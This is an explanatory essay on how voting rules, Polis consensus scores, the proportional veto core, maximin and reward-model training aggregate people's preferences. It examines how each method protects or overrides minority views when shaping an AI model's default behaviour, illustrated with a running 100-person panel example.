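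1. Each participant privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model generates 16 candidate statements from the paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the 16, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting method called the Schulze rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this process to produce several statements for the group to consider.
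5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
6. Each participant writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank these in a second vote.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze rule compares the options in pairs. If one option beats all the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule compares chains of victories, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. Among the 23 voters, P beats Q directly with 12 votes. But Q beats R with 13 and R beats P with 15, so Q has a chain to P whose narrowest win is 13. Since 13 is more than 12, the rule puts Q above P, and Q wins overall. Tessler and colleagues chose the rule because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote the way the two floors of the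 Chinese restaurant did.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained volunteers with a financial incentive, but not professionals. In the main experiments, 1,692 participants in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds of deliberation. They preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the population, and found similar results.

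To measure a minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues used software to score each text by how much it agreed or disagreed with the question. They then estimated how much each side's opinions had contributed to the group statement's score. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the ones revised after critiques, so the critiques seem to have given minorities slightly more than a proportional share of influence.

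This is a better result than averaging gave in the model by Feffer and colleagues, but it measures the position of a text, not whether the minority accepts it. Participants' opinions also tended to shift towards the majority, as the initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether a statement included the minority's view.

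*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz et al., 2026) objects that the finding about minority influence is only an average. The average weight would also be 0.36 if minorities had a weight of 0.6 in half of the groups and 0.12 in the other half. A minority in one of the groups with the lower weight would have no protection, because the Schulze rule readily overrides a minority in favor of even a slight majority. In the panel of 100, it would choose A.

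Chooi and colleagues give an example in which a model generates 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects the insult. They propose replacing this majoritarian standard with the proportional veto core, which lets any group block a share of the options proportional to its size.

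The minority's influence in the experiments therefore probably came from the drafting and the critiques, not the vote. The first model had learned from statements that earlier participants rated highly, so many of its drafts were presumably compromises already. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that the system had no special mechanism for producing a representative range of drafts, and that the second model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. It suggests that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices.

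Drafting may protect minorities less well in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. A later system, *Habermolt* (2026), lets each participant's AI agent propose a statement when an important position is missing from the list. A minority can therefore get its wording onto the ballot, but the Schulze rule still picks the winner from the agents' rankings, so if a majority prefers another statement to all the rest, that statement wins.

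## How much power to block should a minority have?

A minority needs some power to block if it is to keep out an option it strongly rejects, and a place on the ballot does not give it that power. Unanimity gives the power to each person. Other rules reserve it for groups of a certain size or for people who vote alike, and these rules lead to different results on the panel of 100.

### Unanimity

Under unanimity a group adopts an option only if every member accepts it, so no majority can impose a change on anyone. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed this protection against the effort of reaching agreement. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which questions will come up. She expects some losses from decisions others make against her wishes, which Buchanan and Tullock called external costs. These fall as the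 share of votes needed for a decision rises, and they reach zero at unanimity, where she can veto anything that harms her. Her decision-making costs, the time and effort she spends on reaching agreement, rise with the required share. They rise steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few holdouts can demand a concession in return for a vote. She should pick the share that minimises the sum of the two costs.

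This argument doesn't favour a bare majority in particular. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that the best share of votes to require depends on the kind of decision, and should be higher where a bad decision could seriously harm someone. By the same reasoning, a developer might require wider agreement for a hard rule than for a default that any user can change. But Buchanan and Tullock also expected people to win one another's agreement with payments or with support on other questions. Members of a panel that meets once to settle one default have little to trade, so those who object may keep refusing to agree.

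The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that existing arrangements can harm people too. Requiring unanimity fully protects someone from harm by others only if that person is content with what happens when the group agrees on nothing. Rae had earlier considered a person who is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, and who minds a blocked reform as much as an unwanted one. Simple majority rule puts that person on the losing side least often. The case for a higher threshold therefore depends largely on whether unwanted changes do more harm than blocking wanted ones.

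This objection matters for AI systems because an assistant always does something when a user asks for a one-sided essay, whether or not a panel has agreed. Suppose the assistant's default is one of the panel's four options, and the panel votes on proposals to replace it until none passes. The result depends on which option was the default at the start.

| Existing default | Result by simple majority | Result by two-thirds | Result by unanimity |
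|---|---|---|---|
| A: write it | A | A | A |
| B: write it with a note | A | B | B |
| C: both sides only | A | C | C |
| D: decline | A | B or C | D |

A unanimity rule keeps whichever option is the default. It would keep A even though 45 people rank it last, and it would keep D even though 90 people would rather have B or C. If a developer promised to change nothing without everyone's consent, its choice of the assistant's original behaviour would in effect decide the question.

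### Supermajorities

A two-thirds rule lets the panel replace D, because the ten members of camp Z are too few to stop the other 90. The replacement depends on which option is proposed first, so whoever sets the agenda can choose between B and C. If B is first, it passes, and only 45 people would then vote to switch to C. If C is first, it also passes, and only 55 would then vote to switch to B.

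The threshold also determines which minorities it protects. A two-thirds threshold protects any group of 34 or more from a change it dislikes. Protecting camp Z would require a threshold above 90%, but then any other ten people could also block a change, and the panel would be almost back to requiring unanimity.

One technical advantage of supermajority rules is that a high enough threshold prevents cycles. The 23 voters described earlier prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, by majorities of 12, 13 and 15. A two-thirds rule requires 16 votes, so none of these majorities is large enough. No other set of ballots from 23 voters could produce a cycle either. Each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so 23 voters can supply at most 46 votes, but three majorities of 16 need 48. However, the existing default stays when no option can beat another.

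A supermajority rule counts all objectors together, even if they object for different reasons. If 20 people reject option B because of the note and 14 others reject it because the assistant writes the essay at all, these 34 can defeat it, although they want opposite changes.

### Group-aware consensus

Group-aware consensus, the Polis score that Anthropic used in its experiment, depends on how objectors are distributed across opinion groups as well as how many there are. It multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so if nobody in one group agrees, the score falls towards zero however many people approve elsewhere. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, present it as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

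The protection depends on the groups, which the software works out from people's votes:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It drops most people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
3. It uses principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions in which the votes vary most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. People who cast few votes land near the centre, because most of their cells hold averages, so the software moves them outwards to compensate.
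4. It sorts the points on the map into groups by k-means clustering, which makes the total squared distance between people and the centre of their group as small as it can. It tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the most compact and separate ones. To keep the display stable, it changes the number only after the new one has come out best four times in a row.

Suppose each panel member approves their top two options. Camp X approves A and B, camp Y approves B and C, and camp Z approves C and D. The scores then depend on how the software groups the camps.

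| Groups | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X; Y and Z merged | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y merged; Z | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| X and Y, with Z removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With three groups, B scores 0 because nobody in camp Z approves it. If the software merges Y and Z, 35 of the 45 people in the merged group approve B, and its score is 1 × 35/45, or 0.78. If the organisers screen out camp Z before the vote, B scores 1. Ninety people approve B in all four rows, so whether the other ten can block it depends on the clustering.

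Merging X and Y would even change the winner to C. Polis may merge them despite their disagreement on this question if they vote alike on most other subjects, because it groups people by their votes on every statement in the conversation. A minority on one question therefore gets the most protection when its members also resemble one another, and differ from everyone else, on other questions.

K-means also tends to absorb small factions. Camp Y is equally far from X and Z because it disagrees with each about two of the four options. If the software has to form two groups, it will merge Y with Z rather than with X, because merging 45 people adds less total distance than merging 90. Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that k-means can also disadvantage people by leaving them in a group whose centre is far from their position. Clustering methods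 with fairer objectives exist, and Grossi suggests that deliberation platforms consider them.

In practice Polis avoids exact zeros by adding 1 to the number of people who agree and 2 to the number who voted, so a group with no votes gets an estimate of one half. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, says this smooths estimates based on little data. Camp Z then contributes 1/12 to B's score instead of 0, and with three separate groups B scores 0.08. C scores only 0.02, because 55 people withholding approval is stronger statistical evidence than ten people doing so. B therefore ranks first, and an organiser who takes the highest-scoring option would adopt it over camp Z's objection. An organiser who applies a cut-off would reject all four options.

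A fixed cut-off becomes harder to meet as the number of groups grows. A statement with 85% agreement in every group scores 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. To reach Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723 with five groups, a statement would need about 94% agreement in each. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation run by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public participation project, in which 104 people voted online and Polis reported five groups. The groups averaged about 21 people, and any one group could block a statement.

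### Criticism of Polis

The number of groups is less certain than a published Polis report suggests. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected data from 119 Polis conversations and found the reported number of groups for 114. Polis reported two groups in 85 of these (75%) and five in only three. When Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes in 112 conversations, it matched the reported number in 70, was higher in 33 and lower in nine.

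The discrepancy arises because Polis recalculates its groups throughout a conversation, starting each time from the previous result. The groups can therefore depend on the order in which votes arrived, and Gelauff could not reconstruct the reported groups from the exported data. He does not claim that his own numbers are more accurate. But if recalculating from the exported data often produces more groups, some minorities that were not counted separately in the reported score would have been under an equally defensible analysis. Polis also always forms at least two groups, so it divides even a public that largely agrees.

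Missing votes make the groups even less certain. In conversations where participants kept adding statements, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available. Polis fills in the missing votes with averages. Grossi objects that this attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, which is strange in a democratic process. He adds that principal component analysis was not designed for agree-or-disagree data. The filled-in votes affect only the grouping, since the consensus score counts real votes. But averages mostly reflect the larger groups, so a minority member who has voted on few statements will look more like everyone else than she is.

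Polis also influences which statements gather votes, because its formula for choosing what to show next favours new statements and those with high agreement. Gelauff calculates that, other things being equal, after ten votes the formula gives a statement that everyone approved 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected. A statement that appeals only to a small group may therefore stop appearing before many people in that group have seen it. Gelauff found that a software bug had switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026.

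In *Computing consensus*, the anthropologist Connor (2026) makes the more basic criticism that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". She argues that its developers have redefined consensus, which used to mean something people achieved by talking, as a pattern that software finds in votes. She reports that a civic association near Amsterdam stopped using Polis after one trial. Its leader could see no substantive connection between the statements that the software had presented as the group's consensus.

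Connor's evidence is limited to this association, some conversation data and the developers' public statements, and she found no other public complaint like it. The conceptual point still seems right. People who separately approve "be helpful" and "be impartial" have not agreed about what an assistant should do when helping someone means taking a side. Organisers can usefully learn from a high score that few members of any group objected to a statement, but nobody has negotiated anything. Some evidence suggests that other methods represent people better. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants felt better represented by a summary that used a method from voting theory than by one from Polis.

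Bridging scores reward approval across divides, and some do so without clusters. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, places raters on a continuous scale based on their past ratings. It then estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters who share its slant, and scores the note on the remaining support. This avoids drawing a line between Y and Z, but it also means that no group's disapproval is guaranteed to count. Ten people among a hundred have only a small effect on the estimate.

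### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different solution in 1981, which gives blocking power to every possible group, or coalition, of voters. If there are n voters, a coalition T with |T| members blocks an option when all its members prefer the same set of other options to it and that set makes up more than 1 − |T|/n of all the options. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks.

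A large coalition can block an option by agreeing that a few others are better, while a small one must agree that nearly all the others are better. On the panel, each option is 25% of the total.

| Coalition | Share of options it must prefer | Options it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| X (55 people) | Over 45%, so two options | C, D |
| Y (35) | Over 65%, so three | A |
| Z (10) | Over 90%, so all four | None |
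| Y and Z (45) | Over 55%, so three | A |
| X and Y (90) | Over 10%, so one | D |

B is the only option that isn't blocked. Most people would prefer something else to B, but they don't agree on what. Camp X wants A, while Y and Z could both accept C. Blocking B would take more than 75 people who prefer the same alternative, and neither A nor C has that many.

This result partly addresses the complaint that protecting a minority lets a smaller group overrule a larger one. Camp Y does overrule camp X by blocking A, but X blocks two options while Y blocks only one, and X gets its second choice. Both camps, X with 55 members and Y with 35, have influence that corresponds to their size.

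Camp Z fares worse under proportional veto power. Ten people out of 100 can block an option only if the list has more than ten, so with four options they can block none. If a panel voted on many questions, each with a short list of options, a group this size would never block anything by itself. Group-aware consensus, by contrast, gives camp Z an almost complete veto if the software recognises it as a group.

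*Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) reports Moulin's proof that these vetoes always leave at least one option when the list is finite, and that no other way of assigning vetoes by coalition size guarantees a surviving option while ruling out more. A simple procedure shows why an option survives. Suppose a list has one more option than there are voters, and each voter in turn strikes out the remaining option she likes least. Each member of a coalition has struck out an option she likes less than the survivor, so that option can't be among those the whole coalition prefers to the survivor. The options they all prefer are therefore too small a share of the list for the coalition to block the survivor. If several options are in the core, the order of the turns can affect which one wins.

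It is essential that a coalition's members prefer the same options, because otherwise people who reject a compromise for opposite reasons could always block it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stricter version in which each member needs only to prefer enough options, whichever they are, and shows that it can rule out everything. On the panel, camps X and Y would together block B, because every member of X prefers A to B and every member of Y prefers C to B, and no option would remain.

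### From four options to millions

Moulin's definition assumes a short list, but a language model can write endless versions of a statement. Chooi and colleagues adapt the core to this setting by weighting each possible statement by the probability that a chosen source, such as a language model, would produce it. To block a statement, a coalition T must prefer a set of other statements whose combined weight exceeds 1 − |T|/n + ε, where ε is a small margin. The margin is necessary because with infinitely many statements, there may always be a better one, so the exact core can be empty.

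The smallest margin at which no coalition blocks a statement measures how far the statement is from being common ground. Zero is ideal, and 0.05 means roughly that one would have to ignore 5% of the voters in each coalition before no coalition could block the statement.

To find a good statement, Chooi and colleagues draw a random sample of statements, then ask randomly chosen voters, one at a time, to strike out the worst one left. The sample they need does not grow with the population, which is useful for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But by their formula, being 95% sure of a margin of 0.1 or less takes about 10,800 statements, so the first voters would each have to find the worst of more than ten thousand. Even if they compared statements two at a time, each of them would have to make more than ten thousand comparisons.

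Much smaller samples worked well in their experiments. For each of six political topics, a language model simulated 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. Each voting rule then chose a statement using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The table gives the average margin for three of the topics. A lower margin is better.

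| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that picks from the veto core | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0063 | 0.0050 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |

Picking the statement with the most first places did worse than picking one at random, on these topics and the other three. This makes sense, because counting first places ignores how many people rank a statement last. The Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, did fairly well. Even on abortion its average margin was only about 1%, so the case against it is based on what it could do to a minority in a particular group, rather than on its average performance here. The Borda count did better and is much easier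 to explain to participants.

Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write common-ground statements. These were good when the simulated voters were varied, but worse when all the voters were conservatives. In that case, the model's statements on abortion had an average margin of 0.28 if it knew only the topic, and 0.11 if it also had descriptions of 20 voters. The veto-core rule's margin stayed at 0.0013. A developer who skips the vote and asks a model for a fair compromise may therefore get one that suits the general public better than the stakeholders.

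These voters were all simulated, and the same model wrote the statements and ranked them, so the experiments cannot show how satisfied real minorities would be. The researchers did find the same ordering of the standard voting rules in data from real elections and surveys.

### Who decides the weights?

The weights on the options matter as much as the veto rule and can undo its protection. Suppose the organisers of the panel list option A in three versions that differ only in length, and nobody cares which one the assistant uses. Half of the six options are now versions of A. The 55 members of camp X prefer all three to B, and they need only 45% of the options to block B, so they can block it. To block A, camps Y and Z together must prefer more than 55% of the options to it, but B, C and D now make up only 50%. Only the three versions of A remain.

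When only first choices counted, splitting the Chinese restaurant into two floors made its supporters lose the vote. Under the proportional veto core, splitting an option can instead help its supporters win. The organisers could correct for this by using the weighted form of the core and giving the three versions a combined weight of 25%. But they would have to recognise the versions as near-copies, and somebody would have to decide how much weight every other option deserves.

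Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the weights must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a language model that is politically moderate or trained for the purpose. They also suggest picking voters at random and generating a statement from each one's point of view, which is the method they use in their experiments.

Drawing the weights from the voters can return the decision to the majority. If each member of the panel proposed their favourite option, A would have a weight of 55%, C 35%, D 10% and B 0%. Camp X could block everything except A, and nobody could block A. Chooi and colleagues prove a similar general result for weights based on how much voters value each option. If clearly more than half of the voters rank an option first, and it accounts for more than half of the total value, it is the only option in the core.

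The example shows that the core protects a minority only if options the minority can accept carry enough weight. Equal weights on a short list select B only because someone put B on the list and did not list A three times. Real proposals would vary more than the ones in this example, and some members of camp X would probably suggest compromises.

### Maximin

A developer could also protect minorities without giving anyone a veto, by choosing the option that leaves the worst-off people best off. This principle, maximin, is associated with John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and he judged how well off people were by goods such as income and opportunity. He did not propose applying maximin to people's rankings of a chatbot's answers.

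Suppose each person's first choice is worth 3 points to them, and their last choice nothing.

| Option | X (55 people) | Y (35) | Z (10) | Worst-off camp gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Maximin rejects A and D, and leaves a tie between B and C. The usual way to break such a tie, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1970, is to compare the next worst-off, and so on until the options differ. If each camp counts once, B gives them 1, 2 and 2 points, from worst-off to best-off, and C gives them 1, 2 and 3, so C wins. If each person counts once, B leaves ten people with 1 point and C leaves 55. The eleventh worst-off person therefore gets 2 points under B and 1 under C, so B wins.

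Counting camps has the same problem as Polis, because somebody has to decide where one camp ends and another begins. Counting people avoids that, but it leaves maximin very sensitive to outliers. Suppose a 101st member finds the note in option B patronising and ranks B last, with C third. B's worst-off person now gets nothing, while C's still gets 1 point, so C wins outright, even though 55 of the other 100 members prefer B.

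She may be sincere, but any member of camp Y could have the same effect by pretending to rank B last, and would then get their first choice. Under the proportional veto core, with the original four options, blocking B would take 26 people who rank it last.

The points are also questionable because they come from rankings, which leave out strength of feeling. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, however small that person's gain and however large the loss to everyone else. A developer with only rankings could not tell when this was happening.

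## What happens to minority views when preferences are used to train a model?

For most of the feedback that shapes a chatbot, the developer fits a reward model to raters' choices rather than holding a vote. Conitzer and colleagues call this an opaque or flawed form of preference aggregation. Under ideal conditions, it implicitly applies the Borda count, which gives each option one point for every option a rater ranks below it.

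### The voting rule inside a reward model

The standard reward model is a Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who described it in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. The developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

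The formula does not include who made each choice. If 55 of 100 people always prefer A to B and 45 always prefer B, the model treats them as one rater who picks A 55% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree like this, the scores rank the answers by their Borda counts. The proof assumes that the developer knows the exact share of raters who prefer each answer to each other answer, compares all pairs equally often, and lets every answer have its own score. Halpern and colleagues trace its main step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

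If the developer raises one answer's score slightly, the quality of the fit changes in proportion to the gap between that answer's predicted and actual average win rates against the candidates. At the best fit, this gap must be zero for every answer, so each predicted win rate equals the actual one, which is the answer's Borda count divided by a constant. An answer's predicted win rate rises whenever its score rises, so of any two answers, the one with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

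For the panel of 100, the best-fitting scores are as follows.

| Option | Borda count | Average win rate | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: write it | 165 | 55% | 0.18 |
| B: write it with a note | 190 | 63% | 0.45 |
| C: both sides only | 180 | 60% | 0.34 |
| D: decline | 65 | 22% | −0.97 |

Majority rule chose A, but the reward model ranks B first and A third. It predicts that 57% of the panel prefer B to A, although 55% actually prefer A to B. Camps Y and Z benefit because all their members rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers and penalises polarising ones. Critics object that it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

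With only two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so a minority can't rely on this effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on getting into college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

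Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average value to people from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them. For example, a population with no preference between two answers splits 50–50, and so does one evenly divided between two groups with strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each rater instead of one can be enough to distinguish such populations. Developers could therefore learn more about a minority by recording which choices came from the same person.

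Real reward models also don't meet the ideal conditions. A developer needs scores for answers that nobody has rated, so one neural network computes all the scores, and they can't vary independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simplified model of this kind, the fitted scores can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. Since such a model can get even a unanimous preference wrong, it can't guarantee protection for a minority's preferences.

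Training the chatbot then magnifies differences between scores. In the idealised case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the developer optimises for it. If the four options start out equally likely, β = 1 gives B a probability of 34% and A 26%. With the same scores, β = 10 gives B over 70% and A less than 5%. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse. Here it nearly eliminates A, the first choice of 55 people, but when the reward model gives the majority's answer the highest score, the minority's answer disappears in the same way.

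### Near-copies

The Borda count depends on which answers are on the list. Suppose the panel also compares C′, a clumsier version of C that everyone ranks just below C.

| | A | B | C | C′ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count without C′ | 165 | 190 | 180 | – | 65 |
| Borda count with C′ | 220 | 245 | 280 | 180 | 75 |

C now wins, though nobody has changed their mind about the original options. All 100 people rank C above its copy, so C gains 100 points. Only the 55 members of camp X rank B above the copy, so B gains 55. Copies can help the majority too. If the list contained six exact duplicates of A, and people were indifferent between them, A would beat B by 465 points to 460.

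Near-copies are common in training data because a language model usually wrote the answers. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model tends to repeat a few main ideas for a given prompt, so a set of sampled answers will contain the same one several times, reworded, reordered or padded out. A developer can easily delete exact duplicates, but not every paraphrase. The number of versions of an answer therefore depends on what the model tends to repeat and what the developer filters out, and is weak evidence of what people want.

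Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that under standard reward learning, adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the scores of other answers. They demonstrated this with the prompt "Describe Paris", using a language model to write the answers and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Answers about romance had the highest average reward at first, but answers about art did after the researchers added near-copies.

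The paper proposes giving less weight to answers that resemble others. It represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts are close together, and weights the answer by the share of the space that is closer to that point than to any other answer's. Two near-copies then roughly split the weight that one would have had. In the Paris experiment, this kept the rewards for the three topics about the same when the copies were added.

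The guarantee assumes that raters choose almost at random between near-identical answers. If all 100 panel members prefer C to C′ every time, C still beats B even when each version gets half of C's weight. The developer also has to decide what makes two answers similar. An essay with a note on the other side and one without may be nearly the same text, but the panel disagrees about whether to include that note. Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how often near-copies cause problems in practice, and they suggest that real answers about Paris may be more balanced than the ones in their test.

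### Disagreement as error

Many developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. On the panel, A wins three such votes, B two, C one and D none, so A comes first, and it still does if C′ is on the list. A 55–45 split has the same effect as a unanimous vote, so the reward model retains no information about the 45 people who rank A last.

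This requires many raters per pair. If three randomly chosen panel members judge each pair, their majority agrees with the panel's 55% majority only about 57% of the time, so the labels still reflect much of the disagreement and B still wins. A starts to win at about 19 raters per pair. A developer who pays for more raters to get cleaner labels could therefore end up with a model that serves the minority less well.

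Some developers discard the pairs of responses on which raters disagree. Bao, Huang and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that this removes the examples that would have revealed a conflict of values, and teaches a model to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. They add that average test scores can hide the resulting failures. In a pilot, they gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised and handled the difficulty by their criteria. The prompts were synthetic, and the researchers do not present the figure as an estimate of how models behave in general.

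Treating disagreement as noise is sometimes correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average value if people's judgments differ from the average only by random errors that follow the same pattern for every answer. Tired or careless raters might produce such errors, but two camps with opposite views about political essays would not, because their differences depend on the answer.

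Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared several ways of handling disagreement among real raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven small models on each of five versions of the toxicity ratings, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. They measured how much each version reduced the toxicity of the models' output.

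| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority rating. The majority rating worked barely better than a single random rater's, perhaps because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers. Training only on unanimous ratings worked worst, but all raters presumably agreed on only about one response in seven, so those models had much less training data.

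Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries meaningful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. The first conclusion has good support. But averaging people's ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, and an average does not preserve individual views. The benefit may come from knowing how toxic people found a response overall, rather than from representing those who disagreed. The researchers also used one language model to score toxicity, which matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time. Because this method applies a single standard of toxicity, it doesn't measure whether people with different standards are satisfied.

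Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a reward model that records disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model wasn't given the standard each rater had used. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. The drop was a sign that the combined data contained two standards.

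The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, the reward model then preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, down from 32%, and it remained just as good at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts. If the same technique were applied to disagreements between people, a few strong objections would be enough to reject an answer. This could have kept the Pell Grant information in if poorer students had rated answers without it badly enough, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

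### Training for the worst-off group

Another remedy is to identify the groups and train the chatbot to satisfy the least satisfied one, which applies the maximin principle to training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed an early method of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and creates a reward model for each.
2. The software assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
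3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of its own raters, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. At each step of training, it works out which group the chatbot currently serves worst and adjusts the chatbot to improve that group's score.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a chatbot trained with a single reward model must fall short of what a minority wants, and that the shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. They tested how well a single reward model predicted the choices of two groups of users simulated by GPT-4.

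| Size of majority relative to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When a minority made up one-third, the reward model predicted that minority's preferences no better than a coin toss. Making the minority even smaller reduced accuracy further, but by less than the drop that had already occurred.

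The researchers then compared chatbots trained each way with the original model, on three pairs of groups. When the chatbot was trained with a single reward model on 10-to-1 data, minorities preferred its answers to the original's 45 to 46% of the time, so training made it worse for them. With the maximin method, the figure was 56 to 60%, and the majority lost nothing. However, the maximin method was trained on groups of equal size. When the single reward model was too, the figure for the same minorities was 52 to 54%, so the maximin method's advantage was about 2 to 8 percentage points. Each test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers.

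The groups' wishes may also have been easier to reconcile than the panel's. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the method produced reviews that were both positive and short. An essay on a referendum either includes a note on the other side or doesn't, so on the panel's question any gain for one camp would be a loss for another.

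Real groups are also harder to find than simulated ones. The software sorted the simulated users correctly within four rounds, but there were two distinct types of user and the software was set to find exactly two groups. Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement about toxicity among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reward models based on such categories would average away much of the disagreement within each one. Halpern and colleagues describe a successor from 2025 that doesn't use groups. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed splits, so if 30% of raters prefer one answer to another, models with about 30% of the total weight should score it higher too.

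### Nash learning

A third approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It treats training as a game between two chatbots. Each answers the same prompt, and a chatbot's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers its answer. The developer aims for a chatbot that no rival could beat more than half the time. In practice, the chatbot plays against versions of itself.

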